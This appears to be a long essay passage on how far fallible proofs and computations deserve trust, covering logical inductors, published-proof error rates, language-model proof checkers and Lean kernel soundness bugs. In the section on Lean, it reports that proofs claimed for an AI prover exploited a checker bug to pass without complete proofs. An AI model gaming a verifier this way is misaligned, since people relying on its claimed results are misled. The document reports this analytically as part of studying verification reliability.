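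Logical inductors fit this description only in part. Their prices can change on a day when no new theorem arrives, because the traders have had longer to compute. But the criterion counts only worlds that agree with the deductive process's list, so it treats every entry as certain evidence, which Jeffrey wanted to do without.

If its list were empty, an inductor would have no evidence that it had to treat as certain. Its prices would still settle, because a trader needs no theorems to profit from prices that swing forever. In the limit, the prices would obey the probability axioms for "and", "or" and "not". The inductor would never become certain of anything false, but it would also never become certain that 1 + 1 = 2, because learning arithmetic requires treating some entries on the list as beyond doubt.

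### Lists that contradict themselves

People often have to keep reasoning after they discover a contradiction. The logician Joke Meheus points out that working from an inconsistent theory can help to resolve its inconsistencies, because people have to analyse the theory before they decide which parts to keep. She adds that interesting results can be hard to derive from such a theory, so finding a derivation may give some support to the statements it uses. A derivation couldn't give such support if a contradiction made every sentence equally well supported. A logical inductor can't reason this way, because after a contradiction it has no plausible worlds in which to value a bet.

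Computer scientists such as Matthias Thimm and Nico Potyka have studied how to draw probabilities from inconsistent knowledge bases, which are collections of statements that cannot all be true. Garrabrant and colleagues call this work perhaps the closest to their own. One method is to look for probabilities that violate the statements as little as possible.

For example, suppose three entries state that φ is true and one states that it is false. If φ has probability x, each of the first three is off by 1 − x and the last is off by x. The sum of the squared errors, 3(1 − x)² + x², is smallest when x is 3/4. Minimizing squared error therefore gives a moderate probability, whereas the same contradiction would leave a logical inductor with no plausible worlds. The answer depends on the measure of error, since the sum of the unsquared errors is smallest when x is 1.

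This approach assumes that disagreement is a good guide to error. If the three entries come from copies of the same faulty program, counting them separately gives the fault too much weight. And a false entry that nothing contradicts keeps its probability of 1.

Long proofs cause another difficulty, because a contradiction that depends on many entries barely lowers the probability of the false one. Suppose a false entry conflicts with 99 true ones, and removing any one of the 100 would remove the contradiction. At least one entry must be false in every world, so the probabilities that each entry is false add up to at least 1. The squared errors are smallest when each entry has a 1% chance of being false, so the false entry keeps a probability of 99%, the same as the true ones. Fixing the 99 true entries at 100% would lower the false entry to 0, but someone would first have to decide which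 entries to fix.

### Supposing that a theorem is false

One can treat a doubtful axiom as an assumption instead of putting it on the list. For a logical inductor, the conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor over the original theory with ψ added. Someone who wants to know what follows from ψ can look at the conditional prices and go back to the ordinary ones if she loses confidence in ψ.

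She could even start with an inductor that has only the axioms of logic on its list, and add all of PA as an assumption. She would then have to trust only the logical axioms permanently. If she came to doubt one of PA's axioms, she could drop it and condition on the others.

This doesn't help her ask what would be true if a theorem were false, though such questions make sense to mathematicians. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would give rise to an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a certain type of cubic equation) that lacked a property called modularity. A number theorist asked what would follow if the theorem were false may well mention such a curve. She wouldn't answer that 1 + 1 would be 3, even though in classical logic every statement follows once one adds the negation of a theorem to the theory that proves it.

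For a logical inductor, the price of a theorem's negation approaches 0, and so does the price of the conjunction of that negation with any other sentence. The other sentence's price conditional on the negation is the second price divided by the first, and this ratio can fail to converge. If the price of the negation reaches exactly 0, every price conditional on it is $1 by convention, including those of "1 + 1 = 3" and its negation.

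The theorem about conditional prices still holds when the condition is the negation of a theorem, but it then guarantees nothing. Adding that negation makes the theory inconsistent, and every market is a logical inductor over an inconsistent theory.

This matters to anyone checking a deductive process for errors. She would like to know how likely some piece of evidence, such as a failed test, would be if a listed theorem were false, but the inductor gives no reliable estimate of this once the theorem is on the list. If the list contains only the prover's report, the claim may still be priced at 98 cents, so its negation is priced at about 2 cents and she can condition on it. She can no longer do this once the core settles the claim, because the core's verdict is then listed as certain.

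## How often proofs and computed results are wrong

The prover that gets one claim in 50 wrong was an invented example. Few studies have measured error rates for real proofs, and the rates are hard to compare because some studies count every wrong formula while others count only false theorems.

### Published proofs

The most useful count, in Lamport's *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), is based on George Bergman's reviews of only 84 published articles. Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, read the papers carefully, which few reviewers for the same publication did. Lamport counted an error whenever a proof or result contained an incorrect statement that its author believed, and left out misprints and easily corrected mistakes. By that definition, 28 of the 84 papers (a third) contained an error. Of these, 11 (13% of all the papers) had an incorrect result.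 In the other 17, Bergman faulted the proof but did not report that the result was false.

In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport corrected a claim from his talks that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. He should have said that about a third contain incorrect theorems or proofs.

All 84 papers came from Bergman's own area, and they were not a random sample. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 errors both times, though he admits settling one borderline case so that the totals would match. Bergman may also have missed some errors, in which case the estimate of a third is too low.

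Two of the papers had false theorems because they relied on other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. Errors in the literature are therefore not independent, and a second paper that supports a claim may add no evidence if it takes the claim from the first.

Automated counts cover far more papers but are harder to interpret. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers, with 54% of the mistakes in mathematics or formulas. A language model counted the mistakes, many of which don't affect the paper's results. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran a similar system over mathematics papers and flagged 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems. These figures deserve little weight, because Rivin doesn't report how often human readers confirmed the system's verdicts and gives the error rate in category theory as 6.1% in one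 place and zero in another. The system also flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and for four of them it concluded that both Euler and the model were wrong.

A stricter method is to rewrite a paper for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if it can check every step. Recent projects mostly use the proof assistant Lean, and language models do much of the writing. *EconCSLib* (2026), which covers papers on economics and computation, reports no fatal mistakes, but several true theorems had incorrect proofs, and the model found new proofs for them. *KAPPA* (2026) reports counterexamples to three statements in two of three published statistics papers, and gaps in the arguments of all three. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a published proof that fails because one of its lemmas has a counterexample with only 13 elements. The bound that the lemma was meant to establish may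 still hold, so the formal version keeps it as an unproved assumption. These papers are not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate.

A false proof can go undetected for years even when many people care about the theorem. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. To deal with a region that had five neighbours, Kempe swapped colours along two chains of regions. Either swap works alone, but making both can leave two neighbouring regions with the same colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood drew a map on which it failed. The theorem was still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer. Georges Gonthier later produced a version that a proof assistant could check.

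Sometimes the theorem is false too. According to Machine Herald's *Lean Theorem Prover Catches First Non-Trivial Error in a Physics Paper* (2026), a machine-written news report, Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to formalise a widely cited 2006 paper on the Higgs boson and found that its central stability theorem was false.

### Computed results

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, a finite sum whose exact value nobody knows. According to Deley's *The Pentium division Flaw*, half a dozen computers had been running for over a year. Most had Intel's 486 chip, and in March 1994 Nicely added one with the new Pentium. On 13 June he noticed a discrepancy, which he eventually traced to the twin primes 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443.

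Nicely took until 19 October to rule out every cause except the hardware, according to Abort Retry Fail's *Intel*. Dividing 1 by the smaller prime gave a wrong answer on three Pentium machines and the right answer on several machines with older chips.

About one in nine billion random pairs of numbers triggered the fault, and Intel estimated that an average user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. Nicely encountered it within about three months because his project needed so many divisions. The same division gave the same wrong answer every time on every Pentium with the flaw, so if he had used only those chips, repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error.

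Other faults are random. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, but a second run will almost certainly not have the same fault at the same step. Many such faults occur in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), whose volunteers use their own computers to look for primes that are one less than a power of two. A single wrong bit in a long test can ruin the result.

Before 2018, GIMPS used the Lucas–Lehmer test and required two independent runs with matching results. *Double check* explains that each run reports the last few digits of its final remainder, which is zero if the number is prime. Two runs with unrelated faults would hardly ever end in the same digits. The project's program shifts the starting number by a random amount, so the second run handles different data and can also expose some programming errors.

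In 2018 GIMPS switched to another test, for which Robert Gerbicz had devised an error check that runs during the calculation. The test squares a number repeatedly, and the check computes a product of the intermediate values in two ways and compares them. GIMPS rates the results as more than 99.999% reliable. It still wanted double checks, because the program might be faulty or a volunteer might forge a result.

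Since 2020 the program has also been able to produce a proof file, which another computer can verify without repeating the whole test. GIMPS estimated in *First-time Lucas-Lehmer Testing Ends* (2021) that this had saved tens of thousands of future double checks. The project still had several years of old tests to repeat, which could reveal a prime that an earlier run had missed.

### Asking the same judge again

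People increasingly use language models to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this on 888 machine-written proofs, mostly at university level, that experts had marked as valid or invalid. Results for four of the models follow.

| Model | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
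| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

These rates would be too high for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues dropped the easy cases and kept proofs on which a model gave different verdicts across several runs. Stronger models have also come out since the study appeared in July 2026. But a correct verdict did not always come with a correct reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but correctly explained the fault in only 55.1%, as judged by another model that compared its explanations with the experts'.

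Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and ran it eight times on each of 94 other proofs, accepting a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. A single run accepted 23% of the invalid proofs, and all eight runs accepted 15%. If the runs had erred independently, all eight would have accepted an invalid proof about eight times in a million.

The same pattern holds for the valid proofs. A single run accepted 81.4% of them, so eight independent runs would have unanimously accepted only about 19%. The eight actual runs unanimously accepted 79.4%. With 94 proofs the percentages are rough, but the verifier clearly repeated most of its mistakes on each run.

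Using different models may help, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three models 1,000 answers to competition problems, with a correct proof and a marking guide for each. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the answers that all three models passed.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller models were up to about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. Repeating the judgment can average out some of that inconsistency, and a change in the verdict can signal that it is unreliable, but repetition cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

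### Kernels and soundness bugs

A proof assistant is a large program, much of which helps people find and write proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that most of it doesn't need to be trusted, because a small part called the kernel checks each finished proof against the axioms and rules. If a bug elsewhere produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it.

The kernel itself can have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as one that allows a kernel-certified proof of False, and hence of anything else, and describes such bugs as rare but not unknown. A logical inductor that took its theorems from a kernel with a soundness bug could lose all its plausible worlds.

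In the summer of 2026, people using AI tools found several soundness bugs in Lean within weeks of one another. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, dated 22 July, credit Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding the first. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where simpler ways of cheating already existed.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. Lean accepted the disproof. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains that for certain nested data types, the kernel dropped unused parameters without checking them. An ill-formed expression in that position could lead to a proof of False.

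Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. Nanoda did examine the parameters, but the week-old copy used had an unrelated bug that made it accept the particular expression Kumar's file put there. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its programmers had carried over that part of the code. The notes for Lean 4.32.2, which fixed the kernel bug, urge people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

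Two separately written checkers protect very well against accidents, because a flawed proof written in good faith would have to trigger a bug in each of them, which is unlikely. They protect less well against someone who can search for a flawed proof that both accept. The troll who picks theorems to mislead a mathematician can search in the same way.

The Lean notes for version 4.34.0, from September, describe three more routes to a proof of False, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI using the company's internal models:

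- The kernel's answer to a question about two expressions could depend on which questions it had processed earlier. Nanoda caught the two exploits that an OpenAI agent built from this.
- The kernel could skip a check on whether an expression was a proposition. Nanoda accepted the resulting bogus proof as well.
- A counter could overflow and corrupt memory, given at least 18 GB of free RAM. Kernels that didn't use Lean's runtime escaped this fault, much as the 486s escaped the Pentium's.

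We can't infer an error rate for Lean proofs from these bugs, because each needs an input deliberately built to trigger it. According to the release notes, the September bugs matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source, not when people compile their own ordinary code. The bugs are no reason to doubt a particular theorem that Lean has checked in the usual way. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

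A false "proof" may also get past the software around the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that cuts up strings.

Lean had already accepted incomplete machine-written proofs in a similar way. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof-search command report success without giving the kernel a complete proof to check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Training rewards such models for getting proofs accepted, so they can learn to exploit such bugs without anyone intending it.

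Even a perfect kernel shows only that a statement follows from Lean's axioms. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains what else is needed for the statement to be true. If a theorem says that every number passes some computable test, the axioms only need to be consistent, for the same reason that PA can refute any false claim that a program runs forever. For other theorems, such as the claim that q stops, the axioms generally need to be sound.

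### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone defines multiplication wrongly, Lean will still certify theorems about the wrong operation.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five collections of Lean problems for testing automated provers. They ran checking programs over 13 released versions containing 10,318 statements in all, many of them duplicates. The programs raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a machine-checkable certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that no object could satisfy.

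More than half of the 398 certified faults came from one collection of 325 problems, mainly because its files declared claims as axioms. The other twelve versions had 190 certified faults among 9,993 statements, or about 1.9%. The true proportion of wrong statements could well be higher, because the programs could certify only faults that a machine can prove. A forgotten condition, for example, often leaves a theorem that is still provable but easier than the original.

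Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. The equation "a − b + b = a" is therefore false for some natural numbers, since 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. Other errors came from the original problems. One source gave the solutions of an equation with two of the variables swapped, and the Lean version copied the mistake.

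These faults can make a prover look worse or better than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A statement that is too weak can make a prover look better. In 2025 the AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124 from the list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The proof was correct, but the formal version was easier than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

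A second kernel would not have helped, because it would have accepted the same correct proof. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on this task, using 92 problems whose faults they already knew. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but about three in four of its warnings were false alarms, so a person still had to check them.

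## How much confidence a fallible proof deserves

Some published and machine-checked proofs are wrong, so a careful reader has to lower her confidence in the next one she sees. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that once she starts lowering it, she has no rational grounds for stopping.

### A check on every check

Hume accepts that the rules of mathematics are infallible, but the people who apply them make mistakes. A mathematician therefore has to correct her judgment that a proof is valid by a second judgment, about how often she has been right before, and what looked like knowledge becomes a matter of probability.

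He supports this with an example from bookkeeping. Merchants don't rely on an accountant's skill alone to get a long column of figures right, but lay out the accounts in a way that gives extra security. The total is therefore only probable. But a long sum is a series of additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. So even the small additions must be slightly doubtful. For example, if a clerk gets 98% of thousand-step sums right and the slips are independent, each step is about 99.998% reliable.

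The mathematician's estimate of her own reliability is also fallible, so it needs correcting, and so does that correction. Hume thought that each correction would weaken the original belief and that an endless series of them would leave nothing of it. The earlier argument, about the first correction, is sounder than this regress, and De Pierris also finds it much more interesting in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*.

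Infinitely many doubts need not reduce a reasoner's confidence to zero. If the first doubt removes a tenth of her confidence, the next a hundredth, the next a thousandth and so on, she keeps 89% of it. A doubt about an estimate also need not lower it. Suppose she puts her reliability at 90%, then decides it is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. The average is still 90%. If she would have given the theorem even odds without a proof, doubts about the proof can only move her confidence back towards 50%.

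Hume observed that after a correction or two the reasoning in the regress becomes strained and loses its influence, so people go on believing as before. He did not claim to have found an error in the reasoning. His observation explains why nobody is a sceptic of this kind, but it gives no reason to reject the scepticism.

The first correction holds despite these objections, and so does the remark that mathematicians regain their confidence by going over the proof again, then winning the approval of friends, and finally that of the learned world. How much confidence each check should add depends on whether it would miss the same mistakes as the checks before it.

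### From steps to a theorem

Call a proof valid if every step is correct and the axioms are true. A valid proof guarantees its claim, but the claim may also be true when the proof is invalid. Hence

Pr(claim) = Pr(valid) + Pr(not valid) × Pr(claim | not valid).

Take a proof with 200 steps, each 99.9% reliable, whose errors are independent.

1. The chance that all the steps are correct is 0.999^200, or about 0.82.
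2. A reader who catches 70% of flawed proofs, and never objects to a valid one, finds nothing wrong. The chance that the proof is valid rises to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.18 × 0.3), or about 0.94.
3. If the claim has even odds of being true when the proof is flawed, its probability is 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.5, or about 0.97.

The confidence a proof deserves depends heavily on how reliable its steps are. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) gives the example of 1,000 independent steps, each 99% likely to be correct. The chance that all of them are correct is only about 0.004%. The even odds in the last line are a guess, but one with some support, since Bergman reported a false result in 11 of the 28 faulty papers in Lamport's count.

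Errors that occur together can raise or lower these figures, depending on where the errors arise. If they are in the steps of a proof, the proof is more likely to be valid. Suppose the 200 steps form ten groups of 20, and the steps in each group are all right or all wrong because they depend on the same definition. Each step is still 99.9% reliable, but the whole proof is now valid with probability 0.999^10, or about 99%.

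When readers tend to miss the same flaws, their agreement that a proof is valid is weaker evidence. The next table gives the chance that the original proof is valid after several readers have found no flaw in it. Each reader alone catches 70% of flawed proofs. In the middle column, a fifth of flawed proofs contain a flaw that no reader can see, and each reader independently catches 87.5% of the rest.

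| Readers who found no flaw | Readers err independently | Readers share one blind spot | Readers miss exactly the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 95.5% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 95.8% | 93.8% |

Ten independent readers leave about one chance in a million that the proof is invalid. If the readers share a blind spot, even a thousand of them can't raise the probability that the proof is valid above 95.8%. The language model that repeated most of its mistakes over eight runs was close to the case in the last column.

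Evidence about the theorem also affects how likely the proof is to be valid. If a separate computation confirms the theorem, the probability that the proof is valid rises from 0.94 to 0.94/0.97, or about 0.97. A counterexample lowers it to zero. A proof can never be more likely to be valid than its conclusion is to be true, which is a reason to read the proof of a surprising theorem more suspiciously.

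### When the argument is likelier to fail than the event

The possibility of a flaw matters most when an argument concludes that something is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Her probability is then

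0.999 × 10^(−9) + 0.001 × 0.001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The same holds for a proof that an event is impossible, since a flawed proof leaves the event some chance.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each had only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, far above the risk it was meant to bound.

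Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument that it was safe. Physicists had reasoned that such collisions are harmless because cosmic rays constantly bombard the Earth and other bodies, which have survived. But even if such collisions often destroyed planets, all observers would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw in the argument did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

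A flaw in a safety argument is not in itself evidence of danger. If the catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion even when the report's argument fails, the reader's estimate should stay at about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, but they think assuming a very low value without a separate argument would be too bold. The one-in-a-million figure therefore depends on a guess about that probability.

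Their criticism is much harder to answer when the reported probability is tiny. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^(−40) in a talk at Oxford. No track record of human reasoning could support that much confidence in an argument.

Independent arguments can reduce the doubt, because a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others unless they share it. In 2008 Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons why black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume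 the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reader should accept the report's figure of 10^(−9). Her probability is then 0.9 × 10^(−9) + 0.1 × 10^(−6), or about one in ten million. Doubting their method moves her back towards the report's figure, whereas Hume expected every further doubt to weaken the original belief.

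### Proofs as networks

A proof can contain independent arguments too. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, compare a single chain of 2k steps with two independent chains of k steps each that reach the same conclusion. If each step fails with probability ε, the long chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(2k), while both short chains fail with probability (1 − (1 − ε)^k)². With 200 steps in total, each 99.9% reliable, the long chain fails 18% of the time and both short chains fail 0.9% of the time. But if both short chains depend on a lemma that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that both fail rises to almost 6%.

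In *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, the revised version of their paper, Viteri and DeDeo examined how far real proofs have this structure. They turned 48 proofs from the proof assistant Coq into networks in which each node is a claim and each link runs from a claim to one that depends on it. They did the same by hand for five human texts, including Euclid's *Elements* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

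The two versions of Euclid show that what counts as "a step" is arbitrary. The Greek text gives 475 nodes and the Coq version 174,597, or nearly 400 for each of Euclid's. If a step that is 99.9% reliable expands into 400 smaller ones, each of those has to be about 99.99975% reliable. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022), a reply to the logician Jeremy Avigad, favours the view that turning an informal proof into a formal one is a creative act rather than a mechanical expansion.

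Viteri and DeDeo then simulated a reader who marks each claim true or false and keeps changing her mind. In the main runs she begins with a mild bias, so that each claim has a 75% chance of starting out as true. She then revisits the claims in turn, about ten times each. At each visit she looks at the claims this one depends on and the claims that depend on it. If most of them have the opposite mark, she switches. Otherwise she usually leaves the mark alone, but sometimes switches at random. If the neighbours that agree outnumber those that disagree by D, the chance of a random switch is

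1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^D),

where ε is the error rate of a single link. With ε at 1%, the chance is 1% when D is 1, but only about one in a million when D is 3. Her degree of belief in a claim is the fraction of the time that she marks it true.

Physicists use the same mathematics for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. When a magnet cools past a certain temperature, its atoms abruptly align. As the error rate, which corresponds to temperature, drops below roughly 10%, the simulated reader's belief rises steeply from uncertainty to near certainty. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition.

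With an error rate of 1% per link, belief in the final theorem exceeded 99% for most of the Coq proofs, and the lowest figure was 93.2%. For the four colour theorem, whose network had 12,407 nodes, it was 98.9%. A single chain with that many steps and the same error rate would have less than a 1 in 10^54 chance of containing no errors. Belief in Wiles's theorem was 94.1%, partly because he did not cite common lemmas every time he used them, which left fewer links.

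A single chain of claims cannot produce this jump, because the influence of one claim on another fades exponentially with distance along any one path. In a network that keeps reusing earlier results, the number of paths can grow exponentially too, which can offset the fading. Some claims in the Coq proofs support hundreds of times as many others as the average claim does.

Belief also has to pass from consequences back to premises, which Viteri and DeDeo call abduction. They found that too much abduction does harm. In the four colour network with forward links 90% reliable, increasing the reliability of the backward links raised belief in the proof up to about 99% reliability and lowered it beyond that. If a reader trusts her sense of the conclusion too much, one doubt about it spreads through the whole proof, and support from the axioms isn't enough to remove it.

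The simulation helps to explain why mathematicians feel sure of long proofs, but it doesn't show that their confidence is justified. The simulated reader counts agreeing neighbours as separate witnesses, even if she believes them all because of the same mistake. She also starts out biased towards truth, and disbelief can spread through a network as quickly as belief. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a flawed proof might inspire the same confidence, and that testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs for comparison. Kempe's faulty proof of the four colour theorem would be a good place to start.

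### Mathematics as a noisy process

Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, build the chance of error into mathematics as a whole. They model the community of mathematicians as a machine that runs partly on chance. It has a list of open questions and a list of accepted claims, and it repeats three steps forever:

1. Add new questions to the first list.
2. Try to answer the questions there.
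3. Move each answered question to the second list together with its answer, and perhaps delete an old claim.

Each question is whether a string of symbols is a theorem of some formal system, refutable in it, undecidable in it, or not a well-formed formula. The machine might accept different answers if it started again. Wolpert and Kinney assume that the probabilities of the various answers converge in the long run, and that present-day mathematicians' credences match those long-run probabilities.

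They use this to justify giving more credence to a theorem that several lines of reasoning support. Suppose the theorem starts at even odds, and the community is twice as likely to accept a supporting argument when it accepts the theorem as when it doesn't. One such argument raises the theorem's probability to 2/3, a second to 4/5 and a third to 8/9. These figures assume that the ratio is still two for each new argument after taking the earlier ones into account. If the third argument only restates the second, the community is equally likely to accept it whether or not it accepts the theorem, so the probability stays at 4/5.

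One equation in the derivation mistakenly sets this ratio, the "twice as likely", equal to the odds on the theorem before the new argument arrives. These are different quantities, since the odds may already be 100 to 1 when an argument that adds nothing arrives. The later steps don't use the equation, so the conclusion is still correct.

In *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science* (2022), Wolpert and Kinney make agreement with the far-future community of mathematicians a goal. They call a mathematician "calibrated" on a question if her probabilities are likely to be close to that community's, given the results that both accept. Results she already accepts have probability 1, and after some point the far-future community never withdraws a result. The model therefore allows doubt about open questions but much less about a proof she has just accepted. It also provides no error rates,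 and nobody can consult the far-future community to check her calibration.

### Certainty about a theorem, doubt about oneself

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that computers had changed what mathematicians mean by proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can read all of it and see that it is right. Nobody could do this for Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem, which relied on more than a thousand hours of computing. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians accept the theorem partly on empirical evidence that the machine and its program are reliable.

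Paul Teller replied a year later that surveyability matters only because it lets people check a proof, so an argument too long for anyone to survey can still be a proof. Hume's remarks also make the contrast with human proofs seem smaller, since mathematicians have always relied partly on one another's approval.

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that someone can know a theorem a priori, with a justification that doesn't rest on experience, even if they take it from a computer. On Burge's view, people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have reason to doubt it, such as learning that the computer's chip has a division fault. They need their eyes to read the output, but what they see is not part of the justification. So Burge and Tymoczko could agree on how probable the theorem is and still disagree about whether our knowledge of it is a priori.

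In 2009, Kenny Easwaran considered why mathematicians refuse to count some very reliable arguments as proofs. A standard randomised test for primes lets a composite number through at most a quarter of the time on each trial, so a composite would pass 100 independent trials less than once in 10^60 attempts. A programming error is far more likely than that. Easwaran's explanation is that a proof should be transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced by considering its steps alone. A reader of the prime test also has to trust that its author chose the trial numbers at random rather than picking ones that the composite would pass. This is the problem of filtered evidence again, and a low error rate doesn't remove it.

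In papers from 2007 and 2010, David Christensen asked what happens when someone has reason to doubt her own mind. Suppose she solves a logic puzzle correctly, then learns that she has taken a drug, and that people who take it feel normal but get only 60% of such puzzles right. This information bears only on how well she judged the puzzle, and philosophers call it higher-order evidence. It seems she should now be about 60% confident in her answer, but the answer is a logical truth, so the probability axioms require certainty.

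The axioms allow her to doubt her competence in general, but not this particular answer. If T is the answer and Pr(T) = 1, then the probability that she believes T and is mistaken is zero. She would have to be sure that this puzzle was among the 60% she gets right, although people who get it wrong feel just as sure. Christensen concluded that the ideals of rationality can conflict, because respecting the evidence about her reliability may require her to break the rules of logic and probability.

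Maria Lasonen-Aarnio gave a different diagnosis in 2014. She argued that someone who ignores the warning may still know the answer if their reasoning was in fact good, but is unreasonable because ignoring such warnings is a bad policy. This separates knowledge from reasonableness, which are easy to confuse. However, the person with the puzzle can't use the distinction to set her credence, because she can't tell whether her reasoning was good.

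For a bounded reasoner, 60% is the better answer. She could never have obeyed the probability axioms for every logical truth, so she gives up little by breaking them here. The formula for fallible proofs already assumes that she breaks them, because for an ideal Bayesian it gives every theorem a probability of 1, regardless of what the Bayesian thinks of the proof.

A bounded reasoner can also be practically certain of a theorem whose proof she distrusts, if she has other grounds for believing it. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell took hundreds of pages to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. Viteri and DeDeo point out that reaching this result does more to support the axioms than to settle doubts about elementary arithmetic. A reader who found a mistake in the proof would have reason to correct it, but little reason to doubt that 1 + 1 = 2.

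## Probability distributions over all sentences, and what no algorithm can compute

A reader needs a probability for a claim before she sees its proof to work out how far the proof should raise her confidence. The examples so far mostly assumed even odds. A more ambitious approach is to choose in advance one coherent probability distribution over all the sentences of a formal language. Finding a proof is then a step in computing a probability that the distribution already determines.

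### Random complete theories

PA leaves some sentences undecided. A completion of PA adds either the sentence or its negation in each case, without creating a contradiction. Some completions contain Goodstein's theorem and others contain its negation, but all contain 1 + 1 = 2.

As *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains, Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent distribution amounts to a weighted mixture of complete, consistent theories. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it. If the completions of PA that contain Goodstein's theorem have 70% of the weight, the theorem has a probability of 0.7. Every theorem of PA has a probability of 1, whether or not anyone has found a proof, so finding one can change only someone's estimate of the distribution.

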